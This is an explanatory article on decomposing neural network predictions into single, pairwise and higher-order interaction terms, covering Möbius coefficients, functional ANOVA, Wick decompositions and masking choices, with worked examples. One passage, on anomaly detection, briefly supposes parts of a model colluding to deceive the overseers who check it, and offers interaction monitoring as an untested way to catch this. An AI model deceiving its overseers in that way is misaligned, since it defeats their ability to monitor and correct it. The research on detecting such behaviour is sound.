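# Splitting neural network predictions by interaction order, and the problem of exponentially many terms

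## Splitting a prediction into single, pairwise and higher-order terms

A neural network turns many inputs (the words of a sentence, the patches of an image, the columns of a table) into an output such as a score or a probability. Feature attribution means explaining one such output by dividing it among the inputs. Most attribution methods give each input a single number. An interaction-order decomposition also gives numbers to groups of inputs, writing the output as a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on, up to the group of all inputs. The interaction order of a term is the number of inputs in its group.

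The idea is older than neural networks. Statisticians use analysis of variance to split the outcome of an experiment into the effect of each factor and the joint effects of several factors, and game theorists split a coalition's earnings in much the same way. Splitting a network's prediction is difficult because n inputs form 2^n groups, and each group may have its own term.

### Where one score per input misleads

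Methods that give one score per input often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces many such disagreements to unstated mathematical choices, such as what it means for an input to be absent. Joint effects also cause disagreement, because a list of single scores has no entry for what two inputs do together, and methods use different rules to assign that effect to individual inputs.

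Negation is a simple example of a pairwise interaction. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) tested a version of the language model BERT, tuned to classify film reviews, on the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." The sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96. Individually, "never" and "fails" were both strongly negative, but their combination was strongly positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025), by an overlapping team, uses the same sentence and reports that methods that score one word at a time give both words a positive value. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

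Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network without a detectable interaction like this needs fixing. They found one in a convolutional network trained on film reviews. For the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation interaction was 0.778 of the total change in the score. In another review, the opening "A" had almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with the next word, "crisp", was 0.48 of the total, apparently because "crisp" had more effect at the start of a review.

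Single scores can also hide such pairs altogether. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), which examines pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in Google's Gemma 3 language models, calls a first-order method "blind" when the two individual scores in a pair cancel.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, making inputs that matter seem to have no effect. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that detects French in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word doesn't change the classifier's answer, but replacing all of them does. Testing one word at a time would therefore make every word seem irrelevant.

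Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, measured a case of this in a prompt. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name. The prompt included a three-sentence demonstration, in which one sentence gave the last letter of "Bill", one gave the last letter of "Gates", and one joined the two letters. They tried 100 names on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and kept the 77 that the model got wrong without the demonstration. On those names, the "Bill" sentence alone raised accuracy to 100 percent, the "Gates" sentence alone to 98.7 percent, and the joining sentence alone to 57.1 percent. Any two of the sentences, or all three, gave 100 percent. Scoring each sentence by the accuracy lost when it is removed from the full demonstration therefore gives every sentence zero. Scoring each sentence by the accuracy it achieves alone gives 1.000, 0.987 and 0.571, which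 sum to 2.558 although the total effect is 1. The model is closed and the exact figures may not replicate, but the problem with these two scores does not depend on the exact figures.

### The masked score and a running example

To measure joint effects one needs the model's output on parts of the input. Let f be the output for one particular input and let S be any set of its parts. The masked score is

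v(S) = f(with only S kept) − f(with everything masked),

so that v of the empty set is 0. In game theory v(S) is the worth of the coalition S. Masking itself can take several forms: a program can put a special mask token in place of a word, set the word's internal vector to zero, or substitute an average value. The choice affects every number that follows, and Sarpong and Commey go as far as to state that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

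The output also has to be a number, which is easy for a classifier. For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues use a score based on how probable the model's original answer remains after they remove parts of the prompt.

One small example, with invented scores, will serve from here on. A sentiment model reads "not bad film", and positive scores mean praise:

- v(not) = −1, v(bad) = −3, v(film) = 0
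- v(not bad) = 2, v(not film) = −1, v(bad film) = −4
- v(not bad film) = 2

Suppose we want to give each word one score. One rule is to use the model's score for each word alone. This gives −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 0 for "film", which add up to −4, although the model scores the full phrase at +2. Another rule is to remove one word at a time from the full phrase and measure how far the score falls. It falls by 6 without "not", by 3 without "bad" and by 0 without "film", which add up to 9. So "bad" gets −3 under one reasonable rule and +3 under the other.

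*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a better rule could exist for networks that build their prediction by adding one contribution per input. Its measure, the total insertion error, compares the true change in output when a set of inputs is inserted into an empty input with the sum of the single scores of the set's members, and adds up the absolute differences over all sets. For a family of simple polynomials with two product terms that share some inputs, the paper proved a lower bound on this error for any choice of single scores. In the cases they computed, the bound grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs. If a model may use groups of inputs instead, as many groups as the polynomial has terms are enough to bring the error to zero.

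By the same measure, no set of word scores for "not bad film" does better than giving all three words a score of zero. We can add the gaps for "film", "not bad" and "not bad film" and subtract the gaps for the other four sets, keeping all signs. Each word occurs in two of the added sets and two of the subtracted ones, so its score cancels, and the result is always 0 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 13. The total of the gaps without their signs cannot be smaller than that, and scores of zero give exactly 13. However, the measure weighs all seven masked versions equally, including fragments such as "not film" that hardly anyone would write. A measure that gave complete phrases more weight could rate single-word scores more favourably.

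### The Möbius coefficients

The remedy is to give the joint effects their own terms. The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the part of v(S) not accounted for by any smaller group inside S. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the additional benefit the inputs in S produce by collaborating, compared with what they contribute individually or in smaller patterns.

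The calculation goes from small groups to large ones. A single word contains no smaller group except the empty one, so its coefficient is its masked score. A pair's coefficient is its masked score minus the coefficients of its two words, and the triple's is its masked score minus the coefficients of all the words and pairs.

| Group S | v(S) | Subtract the smaller groups | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
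| not | −1 | nothing | −1 |
| bad | −3 | nothing | −3 |
| film | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| not, bad | 2 | 2 − (−1) − (−3) | 6 |
| not, film | −1 | −1 − (−1) − 0 | 0 |
| bad, film | −4 | −4 − (−3) − 0 | −1 |
| not, bad, film | 2 | 2 − (−1 − 3 + 0 + 6 + 0 − 1) | 1 |

The negation now appears only in the +6 term for "not" with "bad". The term for "not" with "film" is zero, so the effects of these two words add when "bad" is absent.

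One formula gives the same values without going through the smaller coefficients:

m(S) = sum over all T in S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, and T runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. The sign alternates with the number of inputs left out. For the triple this means the full score, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three words, minus the score of the empty set: 2 − (2 − 1 − 4) + (−1 − 3 + 0) − 0 = 1.

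Going back is simpler still, since no signs are involved:

v(S) = sum over all T in S of m(T).

The terms for the whole phrase sum to −1 − 3 + 0 + 6 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 2, and those for "bad film" sum to −3 + 0 − 1 = −4. To prove that the terms for any S sum to v(S), we can substitute the formula for m into the sum and count how often each score v(U) appears. If S has d inputs that U lacks, v(U) appears once for every way of adding none, some or all of those d inputs to U, with a plus sign when the number added is even and a minus sign when it is odd. When d is at least 1, there are equally many even and odd choices, so v(U) cancels. Only v(S) remains, and it appears once with a plus sign.

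The coefficients thus reproduce the prediction and every masked version of it exactly. They are the only numbers that do so if each term, like a logical AND, counts fully when all members of its group are present and not at all otherwise. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) cites a proof of this uniqueness, and the table above suggests the reason: once the smaller groups have their values, only one value for the next group gives the correct sum. Other types of term give different coefficients for the same masked scores. Definitions that average over data instead of masking also give different coefficients.

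When the model is a polynomial and masking sets an input to zero, each coefficient corresponds to particular terms of the polynomial. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld give the example of a formula containing x₁, x₂, their squares and the product x₁x₂. The pair's coefficient is the product term alone, and each single-variable coefficient is the sum of that variable's linear and squared terms.

In *shapiq*, a paper on a software package for computing interactions, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) interpret a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which give a location only when combined. This interpretation usually works for pairs. In BERT-large, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld found that "not" and "bad" were each negative but had a positive interaction. They also found that "jolly" and "surprise" were each positive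 but had a negative interaction, as one would expect of two words that repeat the same praise. But a negative interaction between two inputs doesn't always mean they are redundant. If the output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is present and 0 otherwise, the pair's coefficient is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, because the inputs cancel each other out.

Coefficients for triples can't be read the same way, because a higher-order coefficient corrects the lower-order terms and makes little sense without them. In the three-sentence demonstration for joining letters, the pair coefficients were −0.987, −0.571 and −0.558, and the triple's coefficient was +0.558. There was no synergy among the three sentences, since any two already brought accuracy to 100 percent. The triple's coefficient is positive because the three negative pair coefficients together subtract too much. Similarly, in "not bad film", "film"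 makes "bad" worse by 1, and the triple's +1 cancels that when "not" is present.

### How many terms there are, and what they cost

Three words have seven coefficients, not counting the empty set's, which is 0. A paragraph of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75,287,520 groups of five. It has 2^100 groups of all sizes, or about 1.27 × 10^30, including the empty set. Running the model, storing the terms and reading them become difficult at different numbers of terms.

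Computing every coefficient requires running the model on every combination of masked inputs. For 100 inputs, that is 2^100 runs, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs a second. Even 16 inputs need up to 65,536 runs. Muschalik and colleagues saved the scores for their test cases of up to that size so that other researchers don't have to recompute them. Low orders need far fewer runs, because the coefficient m(S) depends only on the subsets of S. For 100 inputs, all single and pairwise coefficients need 5,051 runs, including the one with everything masked. Adding triples raises this to 166,751, and going up to groups of five takes about 79 million. According to Kang and colleagues, the interaction methods that came before SPEX, which consider every group up to a fixed order, only work up to around 20 inputs, whereas methods that score single inputs can handle far more.

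A few runs are at least enough to test for interactions. MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing several parts together and comparing the resulting change with the sum of the changes from removing each part separately. If the two differ, some of the parts interact, although the test does not show which ones. If they are equal, there may be no interactions, or there may be several that cancel out.

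With 100 inputs and four bytes per term, the 4,950 pairwise terms take up 20 kilobytes and the five-way terms about 300 megabytes, which any laptop can store. The complete set of terms would need about 5 × 10^30 bytes. For n inputs, computing the coefficients from a full set of masked scores also takes about n · 2^n steps, even with a method as efficient as the fast Fourier transform, but the 2^n model runs needed to produce those scores are usually the larger obstacle.

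The limit on reading the terms comes much earlier. A person who spent one second on each term would need 83 minutes for the pairs in a 100-word paragraph and 45 hours for the triples. For a prompt of 8,000 words, Kang and colleagues wrote that even if someone could run the model 2^8000 times, the resulting coefficients would be "hardly interpretable". Faster hardware doesn't solve this problem, and a better algorithm helps only if it returns fewer terms.

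There are four main ways to handle the exponential number of terms. The first is to stop at a low order, usually pairs, which leaves open what happens to the effects of larger groups. MacLeod and colleagues warn, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" The second, for sequences, is to keep only groups of neighbouring positions, such as "not bad", on the assumption that words far apart seldom need a term of their own. The third is to search for the few large terms without listing the rest, as SPEX does. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method for attributing interactions at around 1,000 inputs. The fourth is to use a model whose structure makes the terms easy to compute, such as a decision tree. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to groups of training examples, and limits the complexity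 of the whole pattern of interactions instead of setting a fixed limit on the order.

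## Functional ANOVA: terms defined by averaging over the data

Functional ANOVA, also called the Hoeffding decomposition, compares an input with other inputs the model could have received, whereas Möbius coefficients compare it with masked versions of itself. When a group leaves out an input variable, functional ANOVA averages the model's output over that variable's values in the data, so it needs no mask token or blank value. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for input variables that are statistically independent, meaning that their values carry no information about one another.

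### Independent inputs

Let E[f | x_S] be the average output when the inputs in S keep their present values and the others vary as they do in the data. The term for S is this average minus all the lower-order terms:

f_S(x) = E[f | x_S] − sum of f_T(x) over all smaller groups T in S.

The term for the empty set is the overall mean of f. The recursion is the same one that produced the Möbius coefficients, but with conditional averages instead of masked scores. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) also write it as an alternating sum in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. Each term is a function of the values in its group, so "bad" and "good" in the same position generally give it different values.

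Every term except the mean averages to 0 over any one of its inputs when the rest are held fixed (the zero-mean condition). For example, the main effect of x₁, which is the term for x₁ alone, is E[f | x₁] minus the overall mean, and averaging E[f | x₁] over x₁ gives the overall mean.

The zero-mean condition makes the terms orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to 0. Two different terms have different groups of inputs, so at least one input belongs to only one of the groups. When the product is averaged over that input first, the term that doesn't depend on it is unchanged and the other averages to 0, so the product also averages to 0. This argument assumes the inputs are independent, because the input being averaged over must have the same distribution whatever values the others take.

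Since the cross-products vanish, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output:

Var(f) = sum of Var(f_S) over all non-empty groups S.

A group's Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is its share of this total. The indices of all groups sum to 1.

The function f = xy, where x and y are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, has a mean of 0.25. The average output is 0.5 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, so the main effect of x is 0.25 at x = 1 and −0.25 at x = 0. The same holds for y. At (1, 1) the interaction is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the output splits into four equal parts. The total variance is 0.1875, of which the two main effects and the interaction each contribute a third, or 0.0625. If we masked inputs by setting them to 0 instead of averaging over them, the whole output at (1, 1) would be a single pairwise Möbius coefficient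 of 1.

These shares depend on the data as well as on the function. If x and y are each 1 with probability 0.9, the interaction's share of the variance drops from 33 percent to about 5 percent, although f is still xy. Now suppose x and y are again each 1 with probability 0.5, but the output is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The average output is then 0.5 whatever the value of x or y, so both main effects are 0 and the interaction accounts for all the variance.

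We can let each word in "not bad film" be present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others. The interaction between "not" and "bad" then accounts for 66 percent of the variance, "not" alone for 32 percent, and the other five terms together for 2 percent. At the full phrase, the main effect of "not" is +1.125, although its Möbius coefficient, the score of "not" alone, was −1. The main effect is positive because it averages over versions of the phrase with and without "bad", and "not" raises the score a great deal when "bad" is present.

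### Attribution by resampling: the Wick decomposition

*Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) derives a closely related sum by taking two known formulas for products of random variables and replacing the product with an arbitrary function. Its basic operation is resample ablation, which replaces an input with a value drawn at random from the data and averages the output over many draws.

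For a function of two inputs, the effect of x at a particular point (x₀, y₀) is f(x₀, y₀) minus the average of f over resampled values of x, with y₀ held fixed. The interaction at that point, which they call the generalized Wick product, is

f(x₀, y₀) − E_x[f] − E_y[f] + 2 · E_sep[f] − E_joint[f].

Here E_x and E_y resample one input and keep the other. E_sep resamples x and y separately, so they can come from different examples, while E_joint takes both from the same example. When the inputs are independent, E_sep and E_joint are equal and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's pairwise term. For xy at (1, 1), the formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, as before.

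The same paper defines an average interaction, E_joint[f] − E_sep[f], and calls it the generalized covariance because for f = xy it is the ordinary covariance of x and y. Unlike the interaction at one point, it measures how much the tendency of x and y to occur together changes the average output. It is 0 for any function when the inputs are independent, so xy can have an interaction of 0.25 at (1, 1) and an average interaction of 0.

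If x and y are each still 1 half the time but now agree 80 percent of the time, E_joint rises to 0.4 and the average interaction is 0.15. For a product, the interaction at a point is the product of the two values' deviations from their means, minus their covariance. At (1, 1), the interaction therefore falls to (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) − 0.15 = 0.1. MacLeod and colleagues' post describes the interaction as how much the two values are "more together" than you would expect from the covariance.

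The decomposition at one point has the usual 2^n terms, but the average version has a term for every way of partitioning the inputs into blocks, which makes 5 terms for three inputs, 15 for four and 115,975 for ten. Low-order terms still take little computation, because one can first average out all the inputs outside a group and then treat what remains as a function of the group alone, as MacLeod and colleagues prove. A pairwise term therefore takes only a few averages, however many inputs the model has.

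The inputs in these formulas can also be parts of the network. An earlier study examined how a language model completes a sentence with the right name. It found attention heads (units that move information between positions) that copy the name, and backup heads that copy it mainly when the first ones fail. MacLeod and colleagues point out that the study had in effect measured an average interaction between the inputs to the two sets of heads, and that this interaction was large.

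The framework's main proposed use is detecting anomalies. Developers might measure attributions on thoroughly supervised data, then find that the scores look somewhat different once the model is in use. A slightly higher score for one input and a lower one for another might be harmless, but an interaction that never occurred in the supervised data would be a different kind of change. One proposed example is collusion, in which parts of a model that reason about what its overseers will check combine to deceive them.

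They offer this as a direction for research and report no test of it. The small example shows one difficulty. When x and y agree 80 percent of the time, the interaction is 0.1 at (1, 1) but −0.4 at (1, 0). The function is the same product everywhere, and the second figure is larger in magnitude because the combination is rare. An alarm triggered by large interactions would therefore also go off for harmless but unusual inputs.

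### What breaks when inputs depend on each other

Words in a text are not independent. "York" is far more common after "New" than after most other words, and a sentence that begins in French usually continues in French. The proof of orthogonality fails at its first step because fixing the other words changes the distribution of the word we want to average over.

Hoeffding's formula for the terms also stops working. Let x and y again agree 80 percent of the time, and take f = x + y, which has no interaction. The mean is 1. When x is 1, y is 1 with probability 0.8, so the average output is 1.8 and the formula gives x a main effect of 0.8. Of this, 0.5 comes from x and 0.3 comes from y, which is more likely to be 1 when x is 1. By the same calculation, y has a main effect of 0.8 when it is 1. The pairwise term at (1, 1) is then 2 − 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which cancels the double counting in the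 main effects but makes a plain sum appear to have a strong interaction.

Separate resampling, as in the Wick decomposition, avoids this error and gives an interaction of exactly 0 for any sum of single-input functions. But it requires running the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as "New" followed by a random word. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, make this objection to partial dependence plots, which are commonly used to draw main effects and average over the other inputs in the same way. A network's output on such combinations may have little to do with how it handles real text.

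### Hierarchical orthogonality

Statisticians found a weaker condition that still identifies the terms. According to Ferrere and colleagues, it appears in Charles Stone's work from 1994, and Jianhua Huang made it explicit in 1998. Each term must be orthogonal to every function of any smaller group of inputs within its own group. This means that if we fix some but not all of a group's inputs, the group's term must average to 0. A pairwise term therefore contains nothing that either of its inputs could explain alone. Two terms may be correlated if neither group contains the other, as with the main effects of x and y.

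The table compares the two definitions for f = xy when x and y agree 80 percent of the time. The mean is 0.4 under both.

| x, y | Probability | f | Hoeffding's formula: x, y, pair | Hierarchical orthogonality: x, y, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.4 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 | −0.25, 0.25, −0.4 |
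| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4, −0.4, 0.4 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.1 |

Under either definition, the terms in each row add up to f once we include the mean. We can check the hierarchical condition at x = 1, where y is 1 with probability 0.8. The hierarchical pairwise term averages 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. Hoeffding's pairwise term averages −0.24, so it contains part of the effect that belongs in x's own term.

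The hierarchical terms here equal the terms of the Wick decomposition only because 0 and 1 are equally common. If 1 were rarer than 0, the Wick interaction would still average to 0 over all the data, but not for each value of x separately.

Sobol indices lose their simple meaning when the inputs are dependent. In this example the output has a variance of 0.24. Each main effect has a variance of 0.0625 and the interaction has 0.04. The remaining 0.075, or 31 percent of the total, comes from the covariance between the main effects of x and y, and the decomposition provides no way to assign it to either input.

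### Explicit formulas for dependent inputs

In 2007 Giles Hooker restated the decomposition as the optimisation problem of finding the hierarchically orthogonal functions whose sum is closest to f. Solving this directly takes a lot of computation. Three recent papers from one group at the French utility EDF and the University of Toulouse give explicit building blocks for the solution for different kinds of input.

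*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) solves the simplest case, where every input is 0 or 1, with one function per group S. The function's numerator is +1 if an even number of the group's inputs are 1 and −1 if an odd number are, and its denominator is 2^|S| times the probability of the group's present values. For the pair in the table, the function equals 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 when x and y agree and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 when they differ. Multiplying both by 0.16 gives the pairwise terms 0.1 and −0.4.

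Dividing by the probability makes the condition hold. An average weights each case by its probability, so the probabilities cancel and leave only the signs. Switching one input between 0 and 1 flips the sign, so the two cases sum to zero. If all input combinations are equally likely, the functions are the parity patterns of ordinary Fourier analysis.

The decomposition is unique if every combination of values has a nonzero probability. A more general condition, which the paper takes from Gaëlle Chastaing and others, limits how dependent the inputs can be. For any division of the inputs into two parts, each combination must be at least some fixed fraction as likely as it would be if the parts were independent. Real tables often violate both conditions. If a column with five categories becomes five 0/1 columns, exactly one of them is 1 in every row, so most combinations are impossible. For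 such data, Ferrere and colleagues fit the coefficients with a penalty that favours few nonzero coefficients and small values. They call this a heuristic because there is no rule for choosing one best decomposition.

The full calculation for d binary inputs has 2^d unknowns. Stopping at order k reduces this to roughly d^k. In the experiments on Boolean inputs, the pairwise fits covered up to 80 inputs and took about two minutes on a laptop. The fit for the 233-input dataset of fluorescent protein variants included only main effects and took under a second.

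*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to inputs with any number of categories. Each building block again consists of signs divided by a probability. For a single input, it is positive for one chosen category, negative for a reference category and 0 for the rest. A decomposition exists however the inputs depend on each other, but it is unique only when every combination of categories can occur. The exact solution needs one linear equation per combination and is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. Computing it took half a second for a dataset on cars with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one on nursery school applications with 12,960.

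Most categorical tables contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. For these tables, the algorithm starts with main effects, moves on to higher-order interactions and keeps each building block only if those already chosen cannot reproduce it on the observed rows. The search can take time proportional to the number of possible combinations times the square of the number of distinct rows, so in practice it stops at a fixed limit. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the main effects took 10 seconds and reproduced 54 percent of the variance in the network's output. With a limit of 10,000 building blocks and the search restricted to interactions among neighbouring pixels, the algorithm took 15 minutes and reproduced 86 percent. For a transformer that classified poker hands, the main effects alone reproduced 0.3 percent.

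When combinations are missing, the result depends on the order of the search. Ferrere and colleagues give the example of two inputs that are always equal, where assigning the whole effect to either one gives the same predictions. In another of their examples, two binary inputs are never both 1. Main effects can then fit any function on the three combinations that occur, so the algorithm finds no interaction. If "not" and "bad" never appeared in the same sentence in a dataset, the pair would get no term, no matter how the model would treat "not bad".

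*Generalized Functional ANOVA* covers the continuous case. It requires the inputs to lie in a bounded box and their joint density to stay between two positive constants throughout the box, so that no region is empty. Each building block is a product of Legendre polynomials divided by the density of the group's values. Legendre polynomials are a standard family that, except for the constant one, average to 0 over the interval. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the building blocks form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in them, and a small change in the function causes only a small change in the coefficients.

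An exact expansion has infinitely many coefficients, so the method limits both the interaction order and the degree of the polynomials. With 100 inputs and polynomials up to degree five, stopping at pairs leaves 124,251 coefficients, and including triples raises the total to about 20 million. The method must also estimate the densities from data, and the paper gives no analysis of how errors in these estimates affect the terms. The theory covers every order, but the experiments used six tables with 8 to 81 columns and stopped at pairs or at main effects.

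This approach is hard to apply to text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word sequences, and any corpus contains only a negligible fraction of them. Different decompositions can therefore fit the data equally well, so the terms depend on the rule for choosing among them.

### Automatic integration: Neural-ANOVA

The formulas so far treat the model as a black box, but two other methods use the structure of a neural network. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) keeps Hoeffding's original setting, with independent inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The averages in this setting are integrals, which are difficult to compute because standard numerical methods may need at least 10,000 evaluations for a function of five inputs.

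With one input, we can compute the average of the fitted function directly if we train a network so that its derivative, rather than its output, matches the data. The derivative is then the fitted function, and its average from 0 to 1 is the network's output at 1 minus its output at 0. With K inputs, the network's mixed partial derivative (the derivative taken once with respect to each input) must match the data. The overall mean is then a sum, with alternating signs, of the network's outputs at the corners of the input range, of which there are 32 for five inputs.

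To average over only some inputs, one differentiates the network with respect to the inputs in S and evaluates the result at the corners of the other inputs' domain. Subtracting the lower-order terms gives f_S. A single network is enough to compute the terms for every group of inputs, but it has to be trained in this way. To decompose an existing network, one would first have to fit a new network to its outputs.

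Limmer and colleagues tested this on the Ishigami function, a standard example with three inputs: sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁. The true Sobol indices are 0.314 for x₁, 0.442 for x₂ and 0.244 for the pair of x₁ and x₃. The method estimated them as 0.305, 0.439 and 0.256, and its estimates for x₃ alone and the other pairs were practically 0, which is correct. The input x₃ has no main effect because sin x₁ is negative as often as it is positive, so the influence of x₃ averages out. A list of main effects would therefore omit x₃, even though its interaction with x₁ accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

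The experiments included terms of all orders on problems with up to eight inputs. On a simulated piston with seven inputs, the root mean squared test error was 0.039 with main effects only, 0.016 with pairs, 0.0030 with triples and 0.00025 with groups of four. With all seven orders, the error was 0.00017 and training took 858 seconds, compared with 0.00005 and 121 seconds for an ordinary network.

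Results on small real datasets were weaker. In predicting the strength of concrete from eight inputs, the full model had an error of 0.103, compared with 0.074 for an ordinary network and 0.071 for an additive network with no interactions. On two other datasets, a few training runs diverged, and the authors excluded those runs. Networks with the common ReLU activation also fitted poorly when trained through their derivatives. The method is practical up to about ten inputs, partly because it requires repeated differentiation and partly because the number of corners doubles with each input. For a 100-word paragraph, computing the mean alone would take 2^100 evaluations.

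### Oblique projection: NObSP

Caicedo and colleagues start from an ordinary trained network and don't retrain it. Their method relies on the fact that the last layer of most networks is linear, so that the prediction is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. For each input k, the method has four steps:

1. Run the data through the network with only input k active and all others set to 0, which is their mean after standardisation. Record the activations.
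2. Do the same with input k set to 0 and all the others active.
3. Use linear regression to remove from the predictions, and from the activations of step 1, everything that the activations of step 2 can reproduce.
4. Regress what is left of the predictions on what is left of the activations from step 1. The result is a function g_k of input k alone.

Geometrically, this is an oblique projection. Suppose the predictions are the vector (3, 1), input k can contribute multiples of (1, 0), and the other inputs can contribute multiples of (1, 1). Since (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), the oblique projection assigns 2 to input k. A perpendicular projection onto (1, 0) would assign it 3, which counts the shared part twice.

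The decomposition is unique if the two spaces share only the zero vector. Otherwise, a small penalty in the regressions selects one solution. The terms resemble those of functional ANOVA but are not identical. Setting the other inputs to their mean is a form of masking, and a nonlinear network's output at the mean generally differs from its average output.

In its experiments, NObSP computes only first-order terms, one function per input, and puts everything else into a single residual, which the paper attributes to interactions. The main test used a target without interactions, which suits a method that recovers only main effects. The target was a sum of four known functions, including a cube and a sine wave, and a fifth input had no effect. NObSP's curves matched the true ones with an R² of 0.989, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients, two common methods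 that give one score per input. On real tables, where the true curves are unknown, NObSP did better on two datasets in a check on pairs of similar rows, and KernelSHAP did better on most of the others.

In the synthetic test, the recovered curves reproduced 97.5 percent of the variance in the network's predictions. The network was trained on a function with no interactions, so the missing 2.5 percent must come either from interactions the network introduced or from errors in the projection. The residual can also contain the main effect of an input k if the other inputs can reproduce everything that k does, because step 3 then leaves nothing to regress.

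Calibration, the one-time computation of the regression coefficients, took seconds for image networks with about 500 activations in the layer before the last and typically 14 to 25 minutes for those with 1,280. The regressions run once per input, so the time needed to compute the main effects is proportional to the number of inputs. The largest table had 124 columns, far more than Neural-ANOVA can handle. However, NObSP would put the whole effect of a negation like "not bad" into the residual, together with every other interaction in the sentence.

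## How masking and the choice of basis change the terms

We can only calculate the interaction between "not" and "bad" after choosing what replaces a missing word in the model's input and which basis to use. The basis is the set of patterns used to express the masked scores. The running example used invented scores without specifying how words were masked, and its +6 for "not" with "bad" assumes patterns that work like a logical AND.

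### What the model reads in place of a removed word

Most ways of removing an input fit one formula, which *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) uses to compare them. The output for a kept set S is the average of f over replacement values for the other inputs, and the methods differ in where those values come from. A fixed baseline uses the same value every time. Marginal resampling draws values from the data without regard to the kept words. Conditional resampling draws only values that occur together with the kept words, as in the conditional averages of functional ANOVA, and is harder to estimate. Deletion does not fit the formula, because it shortens the input instead of replacing the word.

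| Replacement | "not bad film" without "bad" | What the change in score measures | Unnatural inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | "not ___ film" | The word against a marked gap | Texts with many gaps, or a token the model never saw in training |
| Deletion | "not film" | The word together with the change in length and grammar | Fragments |
| Fixed baseline vector | "not", a vector of zeros or averages, "film" | The word against that vector | Vectors that match no word |
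| Marginal resampling | "not table film", "not the film" and so on, averaged | The word against a typical word | Real words in combinations nobody writes |
| Conditional resampling | "not great film", "not my film" and so on, averaged | What the word adds to what its context already implies | Few, if the estimate is good |

Changing the baseline can change the size of an interaction even when the function and the input stay the same. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) defines Möbius terms relative to a baseline input. For f = xy with baseline b for both inputs, the pair's term is xy − by − bx + b², which equals (x − b)(y − b). At the point (1, 1), the interaction is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 and 4 with a baseline of −1.

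A poor baseline can also hide an interaction that we know exists. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes a network trained on strings whose first two symbols are always identical and whose other symbols are random, so the only interaction that matters is between the first two. Each method was scored by the average rank it gave this pair among all the interactions it found, where 1 means the pair always ranked first. A method called group ablation scored 0.49 with a baseline of zeros, 1.00 with baselines sampled from one set of strings, and 0.53 with baselines sampled from another set.

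### The damage done by unnatural inputs

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, which keeps the other words in place. The paper claims that this removes the word's meaning without creating inputs unlike the training data, whereas masking an image with zero or average values can create what look like real black or grey dots.

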